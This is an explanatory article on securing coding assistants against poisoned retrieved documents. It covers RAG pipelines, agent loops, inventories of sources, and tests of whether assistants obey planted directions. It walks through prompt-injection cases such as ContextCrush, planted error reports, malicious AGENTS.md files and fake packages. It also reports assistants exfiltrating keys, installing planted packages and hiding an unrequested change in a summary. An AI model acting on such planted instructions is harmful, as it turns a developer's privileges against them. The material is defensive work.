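# Whether retrieved documents in coding assistants act as executable instructions, and how to secure the pipeline that supplies them

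## How documents reach a coding assistant and turn into actions

A coding assistant, such as Claude Code, Codex or Cursor, combines a language model with software that lets it read a project, propose or make changes to its code, and in some cases run commands. The model's training text doesn't include a company's private code or anything published after training ended. Developers supply this missing information through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds relevant texts and adds them to the model's input before it answers. These texts may be documentation, code examples, tickets from an issue tracker or files from the project.

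Many different people write the documents that a coding assistant retrieves, and some of those documents contain directions. A model reads a document and can respond by proposing a command, which other software then runs. The document is not literally an executable instruction, because the computer doesn't run the document itself. How close this process comes to executing the document depends on the retrieval pipeline and the agent loop.

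The running example is a harmless one. A team asks its assistant to move a project from version 2 to version 3 of a library, following the maintainers' migration guide, and to commit the result (save it in the project's history). In the guide, the maintainers ask developers to run a formatter, a program that tidies code layout, before committing.

### From document to prompt

The ingestion pipeline collects documents, splits them and indexes them in a knowledge base, the stored collection from which software later retrieves texts. In *Semantic Code Search*, a feature of the code-hosting platform GitLab, an indexer fetches a repository's files, cuts the code into chunks, stores the chunks and then queues them for conversion into vectors. Context7, a service that supplies current documentation and code examples to assistants, processes library documentation in much the same way. Its maker,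 Upstash, extracts snippets, has language models add short explanations and metadata, converts the result to vectors, ranks it for relevance and caches it. So another model, rather than the library's authors, may have written part of what an assistant receives from such a service.

Splitting is necessary because a whole file is often too long and covers too many subjects to match one request well. Wu, Jahangirova and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Chunking Affect Retrieval-Augmented Code Completion?*, compared four splitting methods across 864 experimental settings: one chunk per function, declarations without the function bodies, fixed-size overlapping windows, and a method that merges neighbouring pieces of the code's syntax tree. One chunk per function did worst, by 3.57 to 5.64 percentage points on their main benchmark. Fixed-size windows did well, even though they can cut a function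 in half or join unrelated fragments. Splitting can also separate related sentences in prose. If the maintainers wrote "only for projects that use the default style" one sentence above the formatter line, a chunk boundary between the two sentences delivers the direction without its condition.

Next, an embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. GitLab's *Codebase Semantic Indexing* gives functions, classes and code blocks as typical units. Chunks on similar subjects get vectors that point in similar directions, and the usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between them. For a request with vector q and a chunk with vector d:

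cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. The bottom multiplies their lengths, so that only direction affects the score. The score runs from −1 for opposite directions, through 0 for a right angle, to 1 for the same direction. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, but this example uses three. If the team's request is (3, 4, 0) and the chunk with the formatter line is (4, 3, 0), the top is 12 + 12 + 0 = 24, both lengths are 5, and the score is 24/25, or 0.96. A chunk about something else at (0, 3, 4) scores 12/25, or 0.48, so it ranks lower.

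That score doesn't depend on who wrote a document or whether it is accurate. A stranger's forum post and the maintainers' guide score about the same if they cover the same topic in similar words.

A vector database stores the embeddings and finds near neighbours quickly. The index also has to keep up with the project, since an outdated index gives outdated answers. Stribling, in *Securely indexing large codebases*, explains that Cursor compares cryptographic hashes of files to find the ones that changed, then splits those files again and computes new embeddings in the background. As a result, an edited file can enter the index without anyone deciding to admit it.

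When a request comes in, software computes its vector, scores the stored chunks against it and keeps the k highest-scoring chunks. Wu and colleagues set k at 10, with chunks of 1,000 to 3,000 characters, not counting spaces. Vectors are only one way to search. *Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (Tao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 152 papers, also describes systems that match exact identifier names, count shared words, follow a graph of which function calls which, or combine these signals.

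Many systems then add a second, more careful pass. In the arrangement that Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko (2026), in *CodePoisonRAG*, set out, the first search returns a generous list of K candidates. A reranker examines the request together with each candidate, which the first search did not do, and keeps a smaller number k. The software places these survivors in a prompt template alongside the request, and the model produces its output:

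y = LLM(q, E)

Here q stands for the request itself, E for the retrieved texts and y for what the model writes.

Builders accept text from so many authors because retrieved text makes code completion more accurate. Wu and colleagues tested models on RepoEval, a benchmark of code completion in open-source Python projects. On tasks that call other parts of the project, the models reproduced the original code exactly 34.1% of the time on average without retrieved text, and 46.2% with text retrieved in fixed-size windows. On a second benchmark, built to require knowledge of other files, the figure rose from 9.1% to 28.4%. These models were small (6 to 9 billion parameters), and larger ones may gain less. Raising the allowance for retrieved text from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens (the word fragments that models process) added as much as 4.2 points. Anyone tuning a pipeline for quality therefore has a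 reason to let in more text, which usually means more authors.

### The agent loop

The formula describes one search followed by one round of writing. Current assistants instead run what software engineers call an agent loop. Tao and colleagues describe retrieval and generation as a coupled process in which each step affects the next.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains OpenAI's version. The software sends the model a prompt. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to do something such as edit a file or run a command. If it is a tool call, the software carries it out, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model writes a message to the user with no tool call in it. In symbols, let H₁ be the first prompt, which contains q and any retrieved E. At step t the model produces an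 action aₜ = LLM(Hₜ), the software performs it and gets a result rₜ, and the next prompt is

Hₜ₊₁ = Hₜ + aₜ + rₜ

where the plus sign simply means placing one text after another.

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives the example of a request to fix failing tests in one file. In the first turn, the model requests the test command, the software runs it, and three failures come back as text. In the second, the model requests the source file and the test file and receives their contents. In the third, it edits the source and reruns the tests, which now pass. In the fourth, it writes a sentence to the user. The user typed one line, and much of the text in the model's context, which is everything available to it when it produces its next output, came from files and command output.

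Retrieval can happen anywhere in this cycle. The model may search an index, look for a pattern in the project's files, fetch a web page, or query a documentation service over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting assistants to outside tools and document sources. Inspecting a prepared knowledge base therefore covers only part of what the model reads. The results are added to the prompt and normally stay there until the conversation grows too long and the software replaces it with a summary. A line that the model read in the second turn can therefore affect a command in the tenth.

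The tools have a long reach. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the assistant can use any command the developer could run from the terminal, including build tools, package managers and version control. The same document describes the system as "models that reason and tools that act", and that division of labour settles what happens to the formatter line:

1. The search returns the chunk with the maintainers' request to run the formatter, and software adds it to the prompt.
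2. The model reads the prompt and produces a tool call that names the formatter command.
3. The software checks the call against its permission settings and runs the command.
4. The formatter's output returns as text, and the model goes on to the commit.

In step 3, the computer executed the formatter because of a tool call, but it never executed the guide itself. If the maintainers had shipped a script and the developer had run it, the operating system would have carried out each line as written, every time. With the guide, the model might just as easily have skipped the formatter, chosen a different one or asked the user first. Running the tests in Anthropic's example does execute project files as ordinary programs, but only after a tool call.

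This step between text and action makes the outcome less certain, but it also lets defenders intervene, because software can inspect or block a tool call before it runs. According to Anthropic, when a call is blocked, the model gets a rejection message instead of a result and usually tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

### Why the model has no hard boundary between data and commands

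The notation y = LLM(q, E) lists the user's request and the documents as separate inputs, but in a real system the software joins them before the model runs. It converts the whole prompt into one sequence of tokens, which are integers that stand for entries in the model's vocabulary, and the model predicts what comes next. The user's sentence and the maintainers' sentence go through the same computation, which makes it difficult to have the model obey the user and treat everything else only as information.

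Retrieval creates a security risk because a model may follow instructions that someone other than its user has planted in the retrieved material. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) named this indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. They argued that retrieval "blurs the line between data and instructions" and demonstrated the attack on systems of the time, including Bing's chat and code-completion engines.

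The name "prompt injection" invites a comparison with SQL injection, an old and well-understood flaw in websites that use databases. In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in which David C, its technical director for platforms research, warns against the comparison but accepts that the two look alike. In both, a system acts on data someone supplied as if it were an instruction. In SQL injection, a website pastes a visitor's input into a database command, and the database treats part of that input as part of the command. In his example of prompt injection, a recruiter asks a model to score CVs, and one candidate has hidden a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it.

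Developers can prevent SQL injection because a database engine treats commands and values as different kinds of thing. With parameterised queries, they send the command with blanks in it and supply the values separately, so the engine never interprets a value as a command. A language model has no such separation. David C writes that inside a model "there is only ever 'next token'", and he thinks it very possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection in the way that parameterised queries can eliminate SQL injection.

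Assistants label their inputs. In Bolin's account, every item in the initial prompt has a role, ranked from system through developer and user down to assistant. The software also gives tool output its own type when sending it. These labels help because developers can train a model to give some more weight than others. But the labels reach the model as part of the prompt, and the weight it gives them is a learned tendency. David C likewise argues that detecting suspicious text, training models to prioritize instructions and marking passages as data all impose a distinction that the underlying technology lacks.

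His argument is that a model without a built-in boundary can't offer the guarantee a database developer gets from parameterised queries, which no cleverly worded input can defeat. Such a model may still tell an instruction from a quotation nearly all the time, and training can improve it, but how often it fails has to be measured.

David C therefore prefers an older idea from computer security, the confused deputy, which is a privileged component that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Engineers can usually fix a confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". He concludes that designers should focus on ordinary, deterministic code that limits what the system can do, and should not use a language model where they cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

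### Obeyed, copied or believed

A document can change what an assistant does by supplying directions that the model follows, code that it copies, or claims that it takes as true.

The formatter line is a direction. If the model acts on it, it issues a tool call, which software or a person can inspect before it runs.

Copying is subtler because the model needs no instruction to do it. *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of gets, a C function that reads a line of input without checking whether it fits in the memory set aside for it. If retrieved code uses gets, the model may use it too, and the new program inherits the weakness. Yet builders want retrieval to give the model examples to work from. Upstash advertises its service with a case in which an assistant kept producing faulty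 code for one of the company's own products until the developer pasted in the right documentation.

Retrieved documents also supply facts, which can be false. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers planted texts in a knowledge base and got models to give false answers. In a coding project, suppose the migration guide states that version 3 closes database connections automatically. An assistant that relies on this may delete the lines that close them by hand. If the statement is wrong, or was right for a test release and never corrected, the project now leaks connections. The fault can be hard to notice because the guide contained no command or bad code, and the project's code is only missing lines.

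A defence against one of these may not stop another. Asking for approval before every command catches an unwanted formatter but misses a copied call to `gets`, because the tool call that writes it looks like any other edit. A filter that searches documents for directions misses the sentence about connections, which contains none. The term "indirect prompt injection" covers only directions. A poisoned document is one that somebody placed or altered so that an assistant that retrieves it does something its user does not want, and it can work in any of the three ways. Copying and false belief can also happen without an attacker, since old documentation can cause both.

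### Whose directions count

In the formatter case, the user wants the assistant to follow the guide. An assistant that ignored every direction in retrieved text would migrate the code but skip the formatter, and the team would have to work out why the commit looked wrong. Build instructions, contribution rules and installation steps are all directions, and developers connect documentation to assistants largely to avoid repeating them.

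If a stranger copied the maintainers' sentence word for word into a comment on a public ticket, its text and similarity score would stay the same. It would not have the same authority, because the user pointed the assistant to the guide and never mentioned the commenter. The guide's authority is also limited. By asking for a migration according to the guide, the team accepted the steps that belong to a migration, but not a line in the same guide about changing the login settings of the developer's machine. Instruction files such as AGENTS.md, which assistants load automatically and treat as standing orders, get their authority from the project that maintains them. The vectors contain no information about authority, and the model can only infer it from context.

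David C relays a rule from a discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. An assistant that reads email from strangers should then have only the tools one would give to strangers. Applied strictly, the rule would also block the formatter, because a library's maintainers have no right to run anything on the team's machines. Someone who has that right must approve the formatter command, either in advance or when the assistant asks.

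## List every source the assistant reads and decide which may give instructions

A team can list every source the assistant reads and decide whether text from each one may direct the assistant's work. This leaves less for the model to infer about whose instructions to follow. Review, provenance checks and access limits all start from this list, because a team can't apply them to a source it has overlooked.

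### Making the list

It is safer to start the list with the assistant than with the knowledge base, which holds only part of what the assistant reads. The assistant's configuration lists the servers it can query and the folders it can open. The team can then give it a few ordinary tasks, go through the record of each session and write down where every piece of text came from.

Each source gets a row that answers five questions:

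- Who can write to it? The answer should name the least trusted people who can, even if they rarely do.
- Is it indexed or fetched live? An index holds a copy, which someone can review before the assistant reads it. A live source can change between one request and the next.
- Does it arrive without the developer asking for it? Automatic search and instruction files put text before the model that no developer selected.
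- May it give instructions? "No" means that the assistant should use the text only as information. "For the task" means that it may follow steps that belong to the job for which the developer named the source, like the formatter step in the migration guide. "Standing" means that the text applies to every session.
- What can the assistant do while reading it? This covers every tool in the session, including tools that have nothing to do with the source.

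When different groups write different parts of a source, each part needs its own row.

### A worked inventory

Suppose the team that is migrating its library has eight developers, in a company of sixty that runs a public booking website. The developers use the assistant interactively during the day. At night, an unattended job has it read new error reports and prepare fixes. The first version of their inventory might look like this:

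| Source | Who can write to it | Indexed or live | Arrives unasked? | May it give instructions? | What the assistant can do while reading it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal wiki | All 60 employees | Indexed nightly | Yes, when a search matches | For the task, if the developer names the page | Edit files, post ticket comments, run commands after approval |
| Public library documentation | The library's maintainers and the company that runs the documentation service | Live | Yes, the model can query the service by itself | For the task, if the developer names the guide | Edit files, post ticket comments, run commands after approval |
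| Issue tracker | Anyone with a free account | Live | No, but comments and linked pages come with the ticket | No | Edit files, post ticket comments, run commands after approval |
| Error reports | Anyone who can load the website | Live | Yes, the nightly job fetches all new ones | No | Edit files, run commands without approval, read the deployment password |
| Instruction file | The eight developers, after review by a colleague | Read from the project at the start | Yes, in every session | Standing | Everything listed above |

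The row for error reports is the one to fix first, because it combines the largest group of writers with the most sensitive access, and no person is watching. Probably nobody chose that combination. One developer connected the error service and another gave the nightly job a password so that it could deploy small fixes, so the same session now reads the reports and can deploy code. The team could let the job read reports and propose a change, and leave deployment to a separate step that does not read the reports.

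The issue tracker is marked "no" even though developers routinely ask an assistant to implement a ticket, so the team has to decide what the assistant may take from one. One workable rule is that a ticket can describe a fault or a desired result, but commands to run, packages to install and settings to change must come from the developer or the instruction file. The drawback is that some tickets contain a good fix, which a developer will have to approve by hand.

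Even though only employees can edit the wiki, its pages can contain strangers' text under a colleague's name, because employees paste in answers from forums and snippets from vendors' websites. If this happens often, the team should give the pages with copied material a separate row.

The model may still follow directions in a ticket after the team has written "no" beside the tracker, because the table only records the team's decisions and does not enforce them. The team can use the entry to decide which behaviour to test for and which tools to withhold, and a reviewer can check the assistant's actions against it.

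### A read-only server that led to deleted files

When recording what the assistant can do, it is easy to record what the source can do instead. For example, the MCP server for Context7, the documentation service described earlier, offers two read-only tools, one that finds a library's identifier and one that queries its documentation. MCPProxy's *ContextCrush, DockerDash, and the Death of Trusted MCP Servers* (2026), a vendor's blog post, observes that this read-only design made the server safe by every traditional measure.

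Context7 also let a library's maintainers add custom rules, which are instructions to help assistants interpret the documentation. Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks* reports that researchers at Noma Labs found the service passed these rules on unchanged, and that anyone with a GitHub account could register a library. In the researchers' demonstration, an assistant that looked up their library searched the developer's machine for files that hold passwords and keys, sent the contents to an outside repository and then deleted local files. The assistant used its own tools to do this, since neither of Context7's tools can do any of it.

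Noma reported the flaw, which it named ContextCrush, on 18 February 2026. Upstash began work the next day and on 23 February deployed a fix that sanitizes the rules and adds other safeguards. Noma published its findings on 5 March. Infosecurity Magazine reports no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw in a real attack. NIST's *CVE-2026-75130 Detail* (2026), an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, did not appear until 18 August, so a team that relies on such entries would have learned of the flaw almost six months after the fix.

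Infosecurity Magazine called the flaw critical, but the security company VulnCheck rated its severity 6.4 out of 10, which counts as medium. NIST had not added a score. The score's components are more informative than the total because the scoring system rates damage to the vulnerable product separately from damage to other systems. VulnCheck's *Context7 2.1.2 Prompt Injection via Custom AI Instructions* lists no loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability for Context7 itself, but high losses of all three for the systems connected to it. An attacker needed only a basic account, and the victim only had to use the service normally.

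"Read-only" therefore describes only what a server can do directly, not what its text can lead an assistant to do. In the booking team's daytime sessions, the assistant reads four sources in one context and can take three kinds of action (editing files, posting comments and running commands). Any source can influence any kind of action, which gives 4 × 3 = 12 combinations. A fifth source adds three more, even if its server can only read. The team can reduce the number by dropping a source from the session or taking away a tool.

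ContextCrush also shows that a service like Context7 needs more than one row, because the documentation, the maintainers' custom rules and the explanations that Upstash's models add have different writers. A team might let the documentation, but not the custom rules, give instructions for the task. If the service delivers them together and the team can't filter them, the stricter setting has to apply to the whole service. Popularity doesn't show who the writers are either, because attackers can manipulate rankings and trust scores, as Noma's researchers pointed out.

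### Error reports, tickets and web pages

People think of documentation as something an assistant reads, but they are less likely to think of error reports that way because a program usually writes them.

Sentry is a widely used service that collects error reports. When a page on a website crashes, the visitor's own browser sends the report, so the page has to contain the key that permits sending, and anyone can read it there. Sentry documents this as safe because the key can only submit reports, not read data. A false report mostly wastes people's time when only people read it. Once an assistant fetches the reports over MCP, a stranger can use one to send text to a program that runs commands with a developer's privileges.

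Tenet, which sells security for AI agents, tried this in 2026. *New "Agentjacking" Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Tenet achieved an 85% success rate across popular assistants, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, and confirmed the weakness at more than 100 real targets. The assistants acted on the planted reports even when prompted to ignore untrusted data, so copying a "no" from the table into the prompt gives little protection. Tenet also counted at least 2,388 organizations with keys that accept reports from outsiders. All of them could receive a false report, but only those that let an assistant read the reports are exposed to this attack.

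Tickets reach the assistant more openly, since a developer usually names one and asks for a fix. The ticket then brings in comments, linked PDFs, websites and source code. *IssueTrojanBench* (Singh, Yang and Chen, 2026) tests this situation with 696 adversarial variants of six issues from two open-source Python projects, SymPy and requests. The attack success rate was 79%. Although the variants cover many forms of attack, they all derive from six issues and so represent few kinds of programming task. A team's own tickets may give a different result.

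A tracker that outsiders can't open has fewer writers, but it isn't automatically safe. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) describes how hidden instructions in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for planning work and hosting code, can lead an assistant to sensitive data that the developer has permission to see. Whoever plants the instructions can therefore use the developer's access. Support staff also copy customers' emails into work items, so some of the text may come from people without an account.

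On the public web, someone new can start supplying content to the assistant without anyone editing a page. Some websites publish a file called llms.txt, which directs language models to their documentation. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that researchers found 120 domains whose llms.txt files referred to names nobody had claimed. Whoever registers one of those names can supply content that the original site appears to recommend. An inventory row that lists only "the vendor's documentation" leaves out this risk, so it should also state whether the assistant may follow links and install what they point to.

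Other pages address coding assistants directly. On 5 December 2026 Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported 531 domains that served an identical page telling assistants to copy a project's entire saved history to an outside server. Abbi Labs' *531 websites served AI coding agents a "backup" file* adds that 521 of the 523 hosts with a known address were in two neighbouring address ranges at one hosting provider. That suggests a single operator, so if an assistant compared several of these sites, their agreement would not be independent confirmation. Unit 42 doesn't know whether any assistant obeyed the page.

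The booking team would write "no" under instructions for all these sources. It would then have to decide only which tools to leave available while the assistant reads the sources. Tenet similarly recommends establishing which tools the assistants connect to, whether those tools return untrusted data, and what would stop planted text from causing code to run.

### Instruction files

An instruction file such as AGENTS.md is meant for the assistant to obey, so a filter that looks for directions would flag almost every line. Security depends almost entirely on who can write the file and where the assistant looks for it.

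Sharma (2026), in *The Exponential Rise of Agent Instruction Files*, found about 70 times as many AGENTS.md files in public GitHub repositories in November 2026 as in August 2025, excluding copied and archived projects. Sharma also points out that nothing forces an assistant to follow the rules in these files. An assistant may therefore fail to follow a team's own formatting rule but still carry out an unwanted instruction in a file that someone else supplied.

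#### The file in the Downloads folder

Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* (22 October 2026) describes an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. A coding assistant working in that folder tried to install function-color because the file contained an instruction to do so. Researchers had already identified function-color, a package on npm (the main public library of JavaScript code), as malicious. The firm's monitoring software stopped the installation, but nobody knew how the file had got into the folder.

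Forever Security demonstrated one possible route, in which a web page saves a file to Downloads without a click, under a name the page sets. The firm has no evidence that an attacker used this route on this customer. In *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, the security engineer Marc David (2026) describes a test by the news site BleepingComputer in which Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file by default but showed a download notification, while Brave asked the user first.

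The firm's researchers, Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, then reproduced the attack in an isolated virtual machine. When Codex read the file from the customer's computer, it changed its own settings and ran the attacker's command in more than 90% of attempts. *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (Markovic, 2026) reports that most of these runs used a harmless substitute that opened a calculator, and that the researchers ran the real package once. The changed settings apply to the whole computer, so later Codex sessions load them in every project, even after the AGENTS.md file is deleted.

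The researchers wrote a different file for Claude Code, with a different aim. In about half the attempts, the assistant changed a project setting so that its requests, along with the user's login token, went to the researchers' server. VPNLab.io's *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* (2026) reports that they got code to run within the same session about a fifth of the time. Weizman and Samet found Claude Code much harder to fool, but the gap between 90% and 50% doesn't measure how much harder, because the files and outcomes were different.

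Forever Security sells monitoring for AI agents, so its report also advertises its product. This matters most for its claim that about half of its customers run a coding assistant inside Downloads. Each customer is a company, which can be counted even if only one employee did this once, and companies that pay to monitor AI agents probably use them more than most. The figure is a good reason to check one's own machines, but it doesn't show that half of all developers work this way.

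#### Whether there is anything to patch

Forever Security concludes that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to fix, because an assistant that follows the AGENTS.md in its folder is working as designed. The firm compares it to a browser that displays a phishing page. According to VPNLab.io, neither company commented on the research, and both advise users to start the assistant in the project's directory.

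OpenAI had taken a similar position before. In July 2025, a team at NVIDIA reported that a compromised software library could write an AGENTS.md file during a project's build. In the team's test, Codex added a five-minute delay to the program that the user had not requested, and the summary of the change did not mention it. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* reports that OpenAI replied on 19 August that the attack did not significantly raise the risk beyond that of the compromised library, and that it planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this fair, because an attacker who controls a library can already run code.

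The comparison with a compromised library doesn't show that a text file in Downloads is harmless. A web page that saves such a file can't run code on the machine, but the assistant can, which gives the attacker a new ability.

"Nothing to patch" also goes further than the evidence, since the products already limit when they act and which files they follow. Claude Code normally asks a person before making the settings change in the researchers' test, and it often refuses. Codex follows an AGENTS.md only in a trusted folder, but Markovic notes that Downloads qualifies once the user has worked there. The folder then stays trusted even as its contents change. A vendor could ask the user again whenever an instruction file appears or changes in a trusted folder, or refuse to treat Downloads as a project. Changes like these would keep the basic design but interrupt users more often, and users who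 see many requests tend to approve them without reading.

#### What to record

The inventory should give the exact location of every instruction file that can load, because assistants look in more than one place. According to Claude Code's documentation, cited in Cornelißen's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026), the assistant starts by reading any AGENTS.md in the working folder and in every folder above it, as long as there is no CLAUDE.md there. An AGENTS.md in Downloads can therefore load even if the assistant starts in a subfolder or the user has a personal CLAUDE.md among their own settings. Cornelißen recommends never starting an assistant in Downloads or the home folder, and searching both for instruction files that the user didn't create.

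The list of writers has to include programs, because anything that runs during a build can create or replace a file in the project. This includes libraries that no developer on the team has read. NVIDIA advises limiting which configuration files an assistant can read and write, enforcing integrity checks on them and setting alerts for unexpected changes. Pinning library versions reduces the number of new writers added unnoticed. An assistant that can edit its own instruction file is also a writer, and any document that influences the assistant can cause it to save instructions that it will follow in the next session.

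A cloned repository, a copy of someone else's project, counts as a separate source until the team has inspected it. It may contain instruction files, editor settings and setup directions written by outsiders, though the directions work only if the model follows them. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* describes a June 2026 demonstration in which Mozilla's 0DIN team used routine setup steps to get Claude Code to fetch and run harmful code, in a repository with no obviously malicious files.

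Editor settings can be more dangerous, because some of them run a program whenever someone opens the folder. *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* describes a worm that altered real projects to exploit this. Cloning a project was safe, but opening it in VS Code or starting Claude Code in it ran the worm, without a model having to follow any instruction. These files are executable in the ordinary sense, and they should go on the list with a note that the team must review them as code before anyone opens the project.

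### Comparing the list with what the assistant receives

An inventory made from configuration files lists what the assistant is supposed to read, but a team's ability to check what it actually read depends on the product. In March 2025, Štorek, Gupta and colleagues surveyed seven major coding assistants. All seven gathered context automatically, often without the developer's knowledge, and none offered a way to view, limit or log what they had gathered. *XOXO* (2025) also reports that the assistants usually merged the collected code into one prompt without marking who had written it. The researchers had to intercept the traffic between the assistants and their models to see the prompts.

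The survey is 21 months old, and vendors have changed their products since. The documentation for Codex and Claude Code now lists where each tool looks for instruction files, so a team can predict part of the context. But the documentation doesn't show what the assistant actually read, and it covers only instruction files. A team choosing or reviewing an assistant should check the survey's three points in the product it uses: whether a developer can see the retrieved text before or after the model reads it, whether an administrator can exclude a folder, server or website, and whether the log keeps each piece of text with its origin and retrieval time.

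If the product keeps no such log, a company can route the assistant's requests through its own server and store them there. The stored prompts will contain private code and sometimes passwords, so the company should limit access to a few people and delete the prompts after a set period.

Each month, the booking team could use the log to check the inventory by listing the origin of every text retrieved in twenty recent sessions and looking for origins that have no row. A new MCP server, a new folder or a tracker newly opened to the public should prompt the same check immediately. Until someone has established who can write to an unlisted source, the safest entry for it under instructions is "no".

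## Test whether the assistant follows directions found in documents

The booking team wrote "no" beside its issue tracker, but only a test can show whether the assistant ignores directions in a ticket. The tester puts a direction with a visible, harmless effect into a document, gives the assistant an ordinary task that involves the document, and checks for the effect. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the unwanted action took place. The alert rate is the share in which the assistant warned its user or refused. A tester needs both rates because an assistant can warn about an action and still carry it out.

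### A fake package in 240 runs

Shmueli (2026), in *"Stack Overflow for AI Agents" Sounds Great*, tested Claude Code with Context Hub, an open-source tool that supplies assistants with documentation from volunteers. In March 2026, Shmueli wrote two guides for the test, one for Plaid Link, which connects apps to bank accounts, and one for Stripe Checkout, a payment page. Each guide included instructions to install a package that did not exist and to list it as a requirement in CLAUDE.md, the project's instruction file. Because the package was made up, if its name appeared in the project afterwards, the assistant must have taken it from the guide.

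Shmueli served both guides from a local disk, and neither entered Context Hub's public collection. The guides reached the assistant, which ran in an isolated container, through the same MCP tool that delivers the real documentation. One script restored a clean project folder before each run, and another searched afterwards for the package's exact name in requirements.txt (the list of packages that a Python project installs), in the Python code and in CLAUDE.md. Shmueli tested each guide on three Claude models at four effort levels, which set how much a model reasons, and repeated each combination ten times, for a total of 240 runs, or 80 per model.

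| Model | Added the package to requirements.txt | Added it to CLAUDE.md | Warned the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 80 of 80 | 71 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Sonnet | 35 of 80 | 46 of 80 | 38 of 80 |
| Opus | 0 of 80 | 15 of 80 | 39 of 80 |

Sonnet and Opus warned about the package at similar rates, but Sonnet added it to requirements.txt in 35 runs and Opus never did. In some sessions Sonnet warned about the package and added it anyway. This can happen because the agent warns the user in text and edits the file through a separate tool call, and nothing in the agent loop makes one depend on the other. A developer who reads the warning can delete the line, but one who skims the summary, or sees it only after an unattended run, may install everything on the list first. If an attacker had registered the missing name, that installation could have run the attacker's code.

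All 15 of Opus's changes to CLAUDE.md came in the 40 Stripe runs. Opus warned in only 9 of those 40, so it made at least 6 of the changes without a warning. It changed the file in 1 of 10 Stripe runs at the lowest effort level and in 6 of 10 at the second highest, so extra reasoning didn't prevent the changes. A line in CLAUDE.md can do more lasting harm than one in requirements.txt, because it applies to later sessions too. Shmueli measured only whether the file changed, not how the change would affect a later session.

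Shmueli made obedience likely by telling the model, in the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the user's request), to follow the setup steps in the documentation. In the inventory's terms, the guide could give instructions for the task, and installing a package that the guide requires is part of that task. Haiku's 80 out of 80 is therefore evidence that it follows a guide without question, but weaker evidence of how it would treat a stranger's comment on a ticket. Opus's 15 changes, though far fewer, may be more worrying because adding a rule to the project's instruction file goes well beyond installing a payment library.

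Shmueli suggests that Opus was more careful with Plaid because Plaid is less well known, but also points out that the two guides differed in structure. The wording of the requests could explain the difference in behavior just as well. In the Stripe request, the user told the assistant to follow the documentation, but in the Plaid request, only to fetch it and set up the project.

Shmueli also develops LAP, a competing tool that builds its documentation from official specifications and takes no community contributions, so an independent replication would be useful. Still, searching for an exact name leaves little room for bias in the counting, and the records of each run are public. The article identifies the models only as Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, without version numbers, so the results are hard to compare with those of later releases.

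### How the task changes the result

*Beyond the Payload* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) kept the attack the same and varied the job given to the assistant, whereas Shmueli gave it nearly the same kind of job every time. The paper's benchmark, CIPR (Coding In Poisoned Repos), uses 20 real open-source projects in Python, JavaScript, C and Java. The researchers planted a script in each project and asked Codex, running OpenAI's GPT-5.4, to do ordinary work there. If the script ran, it sent data to a mock server inside the container, and the researchers counted the attack as successful. Another language model read the record of each run and judged whether Codex had warned the user. On a sample of 192 runs, that model and the human reviewers each counted 20 warnings, though they disagreed about six of the runs.

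The researchers combined four tasks with four ways of phrasing the request, three sets of added instructions and two ways of planting the script. They ran each combination on 20 projects, for a total of 1,920 runs.

| Task | Attack success rate | Alert rate |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% | 9.4% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% | 34.9% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% | 1.5% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% | 1.3% |

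The script ran about five times as often when the user asked for the tests as when the user asked for a bug fix. (The paper puts the difference at 4.5 times, but its own rates give 5.3.)

Codex did worse in test runs than in build runs, even though it read the planted file less often. Without added instructions, it read the file in 72.3% of test runs and 86.4% of build runs. When it read the file, the attack succeeded in 51.3% of test runs and 26.4% of build runs. Zhu and colleagues conclude that Codex inspects configuration files when it sets up a project but treats test files as code to run. A team testing its own assistant therefore can't infer much about one kind of task from a good result on another.

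Both rates in the bug-fixing row are low, but an assistant can look safer simply because it did less. In most of those runs Codex neither ran the planted script nor remarked on it, probably because fixing the bug didn't require running it. Terse, incomplete requests had a similar effect, lowering the attack success rate from 25.8% to 20.5%. The researchers traced the reason in one project, where Codex made 52 tool calls after the normal request and 37 after the terse one, and the shorter session ended before it reached the tests that contained the script.

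Many teams would respond to such results by adding security rules to the assistant's instructions, such as a ban on running unverified code. When Zhu and colleagues added such rules to a set of ordinary instructions, the alert rate rose from 10.1% to 14.8%. The attack success rate fell from 25.5% to 22.3%, a difference small enough to be chance, and it was 22.6% with no added instructions. According to the researchers, the warning often came too late to stop the script. This fits Shmueli's results, and it means a team that adds such a rule should count actions again before relying on it.

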